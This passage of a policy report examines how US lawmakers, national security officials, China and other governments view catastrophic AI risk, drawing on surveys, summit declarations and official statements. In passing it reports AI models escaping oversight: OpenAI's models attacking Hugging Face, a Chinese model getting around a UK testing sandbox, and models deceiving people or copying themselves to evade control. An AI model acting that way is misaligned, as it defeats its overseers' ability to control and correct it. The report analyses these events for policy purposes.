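Casar is also preparing a fallback. In November he called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, until people have better control of it. He thinks it might attract Republicans. The day before he first posted the idea, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. A narrower ban would avoid a fight over a new department, but someone would still have to define when AI that helps with research becomes AI that improves itself. Reason notes that the existing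 bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

### From Paris to "guardrails"

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's approach to AI at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

On September 8, 2026, the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason for going ahead. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". His argument depends on China refusing to slow down, or on the United States having no way to check that it had, and not on AI being safe. *Pacing the Frontier* describes the same problem but calls for the government's help with a joint slowdown.

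Trump attacked the warnings about AI. RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026) reports that on September 14 he called himself "the Hoax Buster", said the hoax was the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", and compared it to warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and said efforts to limit the technology were part of a conspiracy. Taken literally, these claims don't fit together well, since a guardrail against rogue AI is only needed if the risk is real.

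Eight days later, at the United Nations, Trump opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He wanted to rename the technology "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". So, like Jensen Huang, he expects AI to be enormously powerful but rejects the idea that it will end the world.

Trump's tone began to change after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies at the end of September. He announced a new AI task force the following week, on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that it is headed jointly by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Trump said that the task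 force would consult AI companies, providers of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House had come to see advanced AI as a security problem, but consulting these groups doesn't restrict what companies can build.

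In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

In both statements, Trump is more open to the idea that AI is dangerous than he was in the "hoax" post, and by speaking of guardrails he has made it easier for other Republicans to do the same. But he has not said that AI could cause human extinction, and "bad elements" could refer to hackers or deepfakes. His two conditions, staying ahead of China and avoiding robust regulation, are close to what Vance and Bessent had already said. A guardrail that slowed the leading companies would probably meet neither condition.

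### Is it becoming partisan?

Congress has already divided by party on AI in general. NOTUS classified 256 members as generally positive about AI, generally critical or mixed, based on their public statements and the bills they had sponsored. Its reporter then emailed every member to check, interviewed ten of them and received written statements from 38 more. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% of Republicans were critical, and fewer than 15% of Democrats were positive.

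NOTUS found a party split and *What Washington Says About AGI* found almost none, but they measured different things. NOTUS counted a Democrat as critical for wanting to protect state AI rules or worrying about privacy, neither of which requires any belief about superintelligence. It would count a Republican who wants quicker permits for data centres as positive, even if he privately thinks that AI might kill everyone. The NOTUS results therefore show a party split over regulation, and the LessWrong post suggests a weaker one over existential risk.

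The NOTUS reporter also found that many Democrats were nervous about looking hostile to AI. When she told members how she had classified them, Democratic staff wrote and called to say that "critical" was too simple, and she moved about a dozen members to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its boss was very positive about AI. Democrats may hesitate to criticize AI because they see benefits in it, because they also worry about China, or because the industry is spending heavily on elections.

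Congress was less divided a few years ago. In 2024 House leaders set up an AI task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, which agreed on 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, said that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". When a president calls something a hoax, members of his party take a political risk by disagreeing. Few Republicans would also vote for the most prominent bill on superintelligence, even if they shared its sponsors' fears, because it comes from two leading progressives and would create a new government department.

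Still, existential risk is much less partisan than climate change. Hawley and Crane are conservative Republicans, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, attended a conference on AI with Sanders in September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Bannon and Sanders had already united in opposing data centres. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that lawmakers in both parties proposed AI safety measures after the summer's break-ins.

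*What Washington Says About AGI* suggests that politicians at both ends of the spectrum may be more worried than moderates. A commenter suggested instead that Congress has few moderates, so most members with any unusual opinion will come from the two ends. Sanders and Bannon have formed an alliance, but this doesn't show that the parties they come from are moving closer together.

Most members also haven't taken a position, which leaves them freer to go either way than if they had spent years calling the danger imaginary. The skinny bill would be a better test than the full ban, because a Republican could support it without also voting for a new department. If it comes to a vote and every Republican opposes it, the split over existential risk will look much more like the split over the rest of AI policy.

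## What do officials say when they are asked anonymously?

Officials who answer a confidential survey have less reason to hold back than politicians who speak in public. In the most detailed recent survey of this kind, US national security practitioners gave a median estimate of 33% for the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Yet most put the chance that AI causes human extinction within fifty years below 1%. The survey didn't measure whether they say less in public than they believe.

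The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published the survey in September 2026. It invited 350 people, and 111 completed the questionnaire between April 30 and July 15. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly half of that group had served in the Defense Department, and a third in the White House or elsewhere in the president's office. Some were former under secretaries or retired generals. The rest of the sample were academics, technologists and other outside experts.

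The survey was confidential rather than strictly anonymous, since the Institute recruited people it knew or had heard of. The Institute published only combined results and some unattributed quotations. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt more pressure to sound sensible.

### One chance in three

The Institute asked several questions about how badly things could go:

| Question | Answers |
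|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 40% said at least 5%; 26% said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | More than half said below 1% |
| How much risk of such a catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

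The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports the first result. It reports that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability they gave. Someone who gives an event a 33% chance expects it not to happen. But the mistake also hides how worried some respondents were. At least a quarter put the chance at 75% or more, and 87% put it at 10% or more. The answers bunched towards the high and low ends, so the median doesn't describe many of the respondents.

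It is also unclear what the respondents were predicting. In the press release, the Institute describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but in the full report it mentions only AI that operates outside human control. Under the full report's broader description, an agent that escaped control for a weekend before someone shut it down might count, and the attack on Hugging Face might already have fulfilled the prediction. The low estimates for extinction suggest that many respondents had something survivable in mind. They could have been thinking of AI that takes over permanently but leaves people alive, which would still be an existential catastrophe, but the survey had no separate question about that.

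The practitioners' lower estimates aren't directly comparable with those of AI researchers, whose median was 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. The practitioners were asked only about extinction within the next fifty years. They also chose from ranges that included "below 1%", which makes a small answer easier to give than it would be in a blank box.

Like the researchers surveyed at UCL, the practitioners were most worried about what people will do with AI. When asked for the top three threats AI poses to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. In joint third place, 39% included humans gradually handing over agency to AI systems.

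### More risk than they would accept?

Of the 111 people who took part in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 56 gave definite answers about both the risk of a catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable. The headline result is that 61% of those 56, or about 34 people, put the risk at or above the acceptable level. Philip Reiner, the Institute's chief executive, and the retired general Jack Shanahan call this "a majority of respondents" in the report's foreword, but it is fewer than a third of everyone who took part.

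The phrase "at or above" also covers two groups. Of the 56 people, 45% chose a higher range for their estimate of the risk than for the most risk they would accept, and 16% chose the same range for both. Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" twice might think the risk is 2% and accept up to 4%. Only the 45% clearly thought the risk was too high, so the answers don't support the Institute's statement elsewhere in the report that "most" respondents thought so.

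Still, these 25 or so people have experience in national security, and they think the world is running a greater risk of ten million deaths than it should. That is alarming even if they are a minority, though their opinion can't be taken as the view of the whole national security community.

The practitioners' views on policy were more moderate than the headline suggests. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The difference between the last two groups is three or four people. The practitioners agreed more on specific limits. Almost all (96%) said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and about six in ten wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10% were opposed. Only 10% would prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous,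 which is roughly what the frontier companies are trying to build.

Respondents had the least faith in international coordination as a way to prevent a catastrophe. Only 44% rated it as effective, compared with about three quarters for testing and evaluating models. Even officials who think the risk is unacceptable may therefore doubt that the most ambitious remedy, an agreement between countries to slow AI down, would work.

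### Who was asked, and who paid

The Institute for Security and Technology found its respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It acknowledges that this convenience sample may contain too many people who already thought AI was important. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way, and 85% dealt with AI's risks or opportunities as part of their job. The results are weak evidence of what a typical colonel or diplomat who has never worked on AI thinks.

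A larger sample does not correct bias in who is invited, though Reiner and Shanahan write that they chose their sample size so that the group would not be "overly biased in either direction". If the Institute had invited a thousand people from the same networks, it would have had a more precise estimate of what people in those networks think.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the survey and was a partner in it. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its head of AI and national security said the survey should be a "wake up call for policymakers". The Institute for Security and Technology says its funders don't determine its conclusions, and the report includes results that are inconvenient for a campaign, such as the low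 estimates for extinction. But the press release left those out and led with the 61%. The funding is more of a reason to distrust the choice of headline than the data.

The survey closed on July 15, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's press release that she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results. The incidents would probably have raised the estimates for loss of control. Their effect on the extinction estimates is harder to guess, since people regained control fairly easily each time.

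### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

An older survey had a much better sample but covered catastrophe in less detail. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) is based on random samples of elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships. The nonprofit CivicPulse ran the survey for the paper and got 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 from different officials a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds.

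Support for regulating AI rose sharply in that year:

| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All | 56% | 74% |

The overall rise was statistically significant. Republicans seem to have shifted more than Democrats, but that difference was not significant. Hatz and colleagues can't prove that ChatGPT caused the rise, though it is hard to think of a more likely reason for local politicians to change their minds about AI in 2023.

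The officials expected AI to cause several kinds of harm between 2025 and 2050. Across both years, 83% thought it would increase surveillance, 69% misinformation and 59% political polarisation, and 53% thought it would weaken American democracy. The question closest to global catastrophe was about war between great powers, which 56% thought AI would make more likely. None of the questions about AI's impact mentioned extinction or loss of control, so officials who feared either could not say so in their answers.

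Democrats and Republicans expected similar harms but disagreed about policy. Democrats were more favourable to most of the policies on the list, including rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", although 72% of all the officials supported those rules. Members of Congress show a similar pattern in public.

Just over half of the local officials said they didn't know enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Their support for regulation therefore looks more like a general wish for someone to be in charge than a considered view of what the rules should be. These results are more than three years old, and the officials may have learned a lot about AI since then.

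### State legislators, MPs and MEPs

Newer surveys of legislators are too small to support firm conclusions. In March 2026, 40 members of the Ohio legislature answered an anonymous poll reported in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation of AI and 7% wanted state regulation. Republicans were more divided, with 28% for federal regulation, 40% for state regulation and 8% for no regulation. The percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 8% was probably two people.

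In Ohio, 80% of the Democrats and 68% of the Republicans wanted either federal or state regulation. These shares are close to those among local officials in 2023. The parties in Ohio disagreed mainly over which level of government should make the rules. Most of the legislators saw AI as a way to save time, and only 3% said people should avoid it. Axios reported no result about catastrophic risk.

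Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff also surveyed state legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). The survey began in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They emailed 7,355 legislators and heard from 129 offices, a response rate of about 2%. Combining the survey with case studies of state laws, they found broad support for AI policy in both parties early on. That support weakened as AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, and as lobbying became better organised. Private views from 2021 are therefore a poor guide to how legislators would vote now.

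In the United Kingdom, YouGov polled 108 members of Parliament in May 2023 for Appraise, an AI policy network. YouGov chose the sample to be representative of the House of Commons. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that 27% were more pessimistic than optimistic, and 63% thought AI's effects would not be fairly distributed. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* adds that 69% had no confidence in existing regulators to govern AI.

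An MP could be optimistic about AI overall and still see a small chance of disaster, as many AI researchers do, so the 44% doesn't show that MPs dismissed the risk. The poll also took place before most politicians had heard much about extinction from AI, and the 2024 general election has since replaced about half of the Commons.

The views of members of the European Parliament are harder to assess. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) studied them by analysing transcripts of committee hearings, with a focus on bias and discrimination. Members speak at these hearings in front of colleagues and cameras, so the transcripts can't show any worries they keep to themselves.

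### Why people might agree and say nothing

In its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that private and public views differ. It describes a "strong consensus" in the anonymous answers that mandatory regulation is necessary, but says this has not led to broad public calls for it.

Officials who privately worry about AI may say nothing because they think their colleagues aren't worried. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Suppose seven of the ten officials in a meeting privately think AI has a 10% chance of killing millions of people. Each of the seven waits for someone else to raise the subject. When nobody does, each concludes that the other nine aren't worried and keeps quiet to avoid standing out. This can last for years because each person's silence misleads the others.

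The other explanation is that officials fear the consequences of speaking. An official may know that colleagues agree but keep quiet to avoid sounding like a crank, annoying a minister or losing a promotion. In January 2026 the US Defense Department wrote in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An officer who believed the opposite would have to contradict official policy to say so.

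Publishing a good survey could be enough to start a conversation if officials stay quiet because they are wrong about what their colleagues think. It would help much less if they are afraid for their careers, because it wouldn't change what happens to the first person who speaks.

The Institute for Security and Technology has weak evidence for its version of the gap, including for the private consensus. Its survey asked about regulation only in an optional cybersecurity section, which 42 people completed, and the questions covered only AI's cyber risks. Of these respondents, 93% favoured some kind of standard, but they disagreed about which kind. Mandatory federal requirements across all sectors had 26% support, less than either standards for individual sectors or a mixture of the two. An official could also want security standards for power stations without thinking that AI threatens humanity.

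The written comments look more like pluralistic ignorance. Respondents almost all agreed that the national security community underestimates how fast AI is progressing, and many thought it neglects loss of control. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Most of the 111 expect AGI by 2032 and see a real chance of losing control, so if they are typical of that community, they are wrong about their colleagues. But given how the Institute found them, they are probably more worried than most, in which case they may be right that their colleagues are complacent.

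The question also invited criticism, because the Institute asked for the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI, and almost any answer would imply that colleagues were missing something. Not all respondents thought their colleagues were overlooking the danger, and one complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk".

A proper test for pluralistic ignorance would be to ask a random sample of officials to estimate the risk themselves and to guess what most of their colleagues would say. Guesses much lower than the officials' own estimates would be good evidence of it. The Institute reports no such question, and neither do the surveys of local officials and legislators.

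There is even less evidence about what officials risk by speaking openly. None of these surveys reports whether respondents had held back a view on AI. Some of the Institute's respondents had left government and had less to lose, so comparing their answers with those of serving officials might have shown whether such risks affect what people say, but the published results combine the two groups. The reporter at NOTUS did find Democratic offices nervous about appearing hostile to AI. That suggests some politicians think criticising the technology could hurt them, but not that they are hiding a fear of extinction.

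Officials may also stay silent for reasons other than fear of punishment. Many civil servants and officers aren't supposed to campaign in public on any subject. Others think misuse by adversaries is more urgent, or don't know which policy they would support. Most local officials in 2023 felt too uninformed to make decisions about AI, and people who feel uninformed tend to say little.

Fortune (2026) reports that more than 125 British lawmakers publicly support a campaign to have superintelligence formally recognised as a threat to national and global security. MPs who thought they were alone in this concern can now see from the list of supporters that others share it.

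## Do other governments accept the risk?

At an AI summit in 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Governments have held three more summits, but none of the declarations obliges anyone to prevent a catastrophe, and the latest two barely mention the risk. Chinese officials have gone further in their own documents, and in November 2026 an author in the Communist Party's theory journal warned of a threat to human survival. But in September, Beijing had treated Dario Amodei's call to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back.

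### Four summits

The main declarations differ in who signed them and in the worst danger they mention:

| Summit | Who signed | Worst danger mentioned | What signatories promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | "Catastrophic" harm | To cooperate, study the risks and act "as appropriate" |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and UK but not China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | To work on thresholds for severe risks |
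| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Damage to the integrity of information | To keep cooperating on access, jobs, energy use and trust |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Security, in general terms | To support voluntary projects |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories included Saudi Arabia, Israel, Kenya, Brazil and Ukraine, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

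A government could sign the declaration without being very worried. "Potential" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a million, and the declaration doesn't mention extinction or give a date. The signatories called understanding the risks and the ways to address them "especially urgent". They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which lets each state decide what is appropriate. A government would meet that commitment by attending the later meetings and paying for some research.

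In Seoul, ministers came closer to describing loss of control. Their list of severe risks included a model's "propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also agreed to propose thresholds by the next summit for when a model's abilities would create severe risks unless those risks were reduced. China took part in the ministers' meeting but didn't sign their statement.

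The Paris statement contained no thresholds. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the statement was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign it, but they gave different reasons. Vice President Vance had come to Paris to talk about opportunity instead of safety, while a British government spokesperson complained that the text did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Critics suspected that Britain mainly wanted to avoid a split with Washington. Refusing to sign the statement does not show that a government dismissed the danger.

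In New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The declaration had roughly three times as many signatories as the one at Bletchley, and it left out the earlier language about catastrophe. Governments may have lost interest in the risk, but each summit's host also has a lot of influence over its subject. France wanted investment and India wanted wider access to AI, so the later declarations are weak evidence that the countries that signed at Bletchley had changed their minds.

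### What Chinese officials have written

China spoke about loss of control over AI several years before the alarm of 2026. In July 2023 its ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the pause button" on AI at critical moments.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, oversaw a national AI safety framework published in September 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the framework's drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. An expanded version a year later added a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence as the first step in this scenario. It also introduced a principle of "preventing loss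 of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website later linked to threats to human survival.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said, more mildly, that AI should "always remain under human control". That is consistent with believing that loss of control is a serious danger, but almost any politician could say it, whatever they thought of the risk.

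Chinese regulators have also begun to write rules. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Developers may commission outside safety assessments, but China has not proposed putting evaluators inside companies, which Amodei wants. In August a senior foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. On November 3 the country's economic planning agency said it would accelerate the legislation itself and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported. Such a law could deal mostly with data, content and industrial policy, so the plan doesn't by itself show that Beijing fears losing control of AI. The government put an AI law on its legislative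 plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it.

Chinese officials often talk about nearer-term dangers. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing's "more immediate nightmare" is people using AI to tear society apart. But Chinese officials can't treat escaping models as a purely American problem, because in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

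### The essay in *Qiushi*

The strongest Chinese warning appeared on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026), was published under the name Qing Yuan. Qing discusses forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, then gives a "more alarming" warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals humans did not expect during an intelligence explosion, and that major risks to human survival might even appear.

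Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his assessment but cautions that the journal may be expressing its own view rather than a change in policy. It adds that some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, which need not mean AI that rapidly improves itself.

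The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Much of the rest is about the gap between rich and poor countries, the slow pace of international negotiations, and "certain countries" that use export controls to divide the AI industry. Qing wants governments to share safety tools, draw red lines and keep AI under human control, but does not ask anyone to slow down. Because countries distrust each other, Qing recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is a sensible way to build trust over many years, but an odd choice if the threat to survival is close.

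Still, the passage was probably deliberate. On November 27 the journal's website repeated it word for word in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026). This doesn't show that Xi agrees with it, but a Chinese official who wants to bring up extinction can now quote the Party's journal.

The website had also discussed loss of control in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟言, 2026) explained the attack with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that covers the Earth in paperclips because making them is its only goal. The commentary quoted both Hinton and LeCun, and concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. It also blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety, and criticised the EU for regulating so strictly that it discourages innovation.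 The commentary thus used the risk partly to argue that China governs AI better than its rivals do.

Two months before the *Qiushi* essay, Sheehan had described China's leaders as less focused on such scenarios. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), he said that Americans fit each safety incident into a story about approaching AGI, while China's political leaders have not been drawn to that conclusion. He said Xi sees AI as something that can improve a huge number of industries. One essay is not enough to show that the leadership's view has changed.

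### A "Cold War playbook"

Amodei's September essay called for slower AI development. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that it also asked the US government to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of Chinese hands. That would include tougher action against smugglers and against Chinese companies' use of data centres in other countries. Beijing saw these two requests very differently. Amodei also warned of "grave danger" to the United States and other countries if China took the lead.

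China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a harsher editorial in the state-backed newspaper, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's AI development. Two days later, the newspaper's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

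A Chinese official could believe that AI threatens human survival and still reject a deal to slow its development. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that American companies are eight months ahead and that both countries then halve their pace. China would then need sixteen months to reach the point where the American companies are today. If the United States also cut off China's supply of chips, China would move at less than half speed and fall further behind. Everyone would have more time to make AI safe, but China would sacrifice more.

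Amodei's position also makes sense from his perspective. If Chinese companies were about to catch up, American companies could not slow down without losing their lead, so chip controls would give them time to be careful. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down too. But chip controls, though meant to make an American slowdown possible, also give China a reason to refuse to slow down.

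The Global Times editorial itself treated loss of control as a real danger and argued that excluding China from global AI development would increase it. Some people who build AI in China hold similar beliefs. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who expects AI to overtake his own work within a year and calls the competition a "cruel arms race". He keeps going because he thinks other companies would build the models anyway, a reason people at Anthropic also give. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

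Distrust could also be an excuse, since a government that simply wanted to race would accuse its rivals of bad faith too. A good test would be to offer China a slowdown that both sides could verify, without new chip controls, but no American government has made that offer. Chinese companies are open about their interest in recursive self-improvement. Zhipu, for example, hopes that its next model will be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers who can use American work on alignment. If their government thinks the same, it has less reason to slow them down.

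The United States and China are at least talking about AI. On November 20, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

### Britain and the European Union

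British officials have discussed losing control of AI more directly than most. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic intelligence service MI5, said his agency had begun to consider future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He said it would be reckless to ignore the possibility of harm, though he was not predicting a Hollywood film scenario. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and funds research on keeping AI under control.

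The British government has been slower to pass laws. In July 2024 it promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but by the start of 2026 it had not published a bill. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to emphasise crime and national security. The institute continued to work on loss of control, but the new name suggests that ministers find work on crime and security easiest to justify in public. More than 125 lawmakers want the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, which would go beyond the declaration Britain signed at Bletchley.

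Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the 2023 statement on extinction in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September. Few leaders of comparable rank have endorsed it so directly. EU law also requires companies that make the most capable models to assess serious risks, and the official code of practice for those companies lists loss of control as one of them. These legal duties make the EU's acceptance of the risk easier to believe than a summit declaration.

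Europe is also worried about falling behind. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of its AI rules, after companies and several governments complained about their cost. The delay would apply to AI used in areas such as hiring and credit, not to the duties of frontier developers. But it shows that even the EU is sensitive to the argument that regulation slows growth.

### Access first

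For many governments, the most obvious problem with AI is that it is concentrated in other countries. Qing cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of AI venture capital. A minister in a country with few data centres could reasonably see a global slowdown as a rule that keeps the current leaders ahead.

India's government has taken this view further than most. Its AI guidelines, published in November 2025, include the principle "innovation over restraint", meaning that responsible innovation should usually come before caution. The government also subsidizes computing power, giving Indian researchers and start-ups cheap access to tens of thousands of advanced chips. At the summit in New Delhi, it promoted a charter on spreading access to AI.

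But India hasn't rejected the risk. It signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, and its guidelines list loss of control among the dangers of AI. It has different priorities, much like the researchers who think a catastrophe is possible but worry more about misinformation. Poor harvests and doctor shortages harm people every year, and Indian officials hope AI can help with both. They also have little power over models built in California or Beijing, so a stricter Indian law would do less to prevent a catastrophe than a stricter American or Chinese one.

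Both the Bletchley signatories and the Chinese government have tried to win over such countries. In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories promised to help developing countries as well as to work on frontier risks. China has gone further by founding a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Qing presents as a response to the demands of the global South. If safety advocates ask these governments to support limits on AI without offering them a share of its benefits, many of the governments will prefer a competing offer.

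### At the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI without a vote. When it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. Most governments therefore want an international body to study the risks, but their votes don't commit them to accepting its findings.

The disagreement had widened by the autumn, when Trump and his science adviser both spoke at the United Nations against global governance of AI. In September, China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, urged governments to be cautious about military AI, to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, perhaps partly because the United States cannot exclude it there. The best-known warnings about losing control of the future came from Altman and Amodei, who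 don't represent governments.

### Possible, but not yet urgent

Governments broadly agree that an AI catastrophe is possible. The United States, China, India, Britain and the EU all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which says so, and later Chinese, British and European documents describe loss of control in more detail. But a government's position can change after it signs. The United States signed under President Biden, and three years later his successor called the danger a hoax. There is no sign that governments agree the risk of extinction in particular is significant, and no group of governments has put a probability on it.

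Governments agree much less about how urgent the risk is. They can move quickly when they think a global danger is urgent. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and by 1987 two dozen countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on the chemicals responsible. Three years after Bletchley, governments have no comparable treaty on frontier AI, and they never adopted the thresholds they promised in Seoul. The comparison is a little unfair, because instruments had measured the damage to the ozone layer and industry could develop substitutes for the chemicals. AI catastrophe remains a forecast, and a country that slows down could lose money and military power. These are reasons why governments haven't treated the danger as urgent, and so far neither the American nor the Chinese government has been willing to slow its own companies down because of it.

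## How does disagreement weaken the case for policy?

On September 29, 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. The state legislature had passed it by large margins. The scientists who built modern AI were split over the bill, and its opponents used the disagreement to their advantage. Disagreement among experts makes opposition to a law respectable and delay easier to defend, though it rarely defeats the law by itself.

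### What SB 1047 would have done

The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions of those models that someone had spent more than $10 million retraining.

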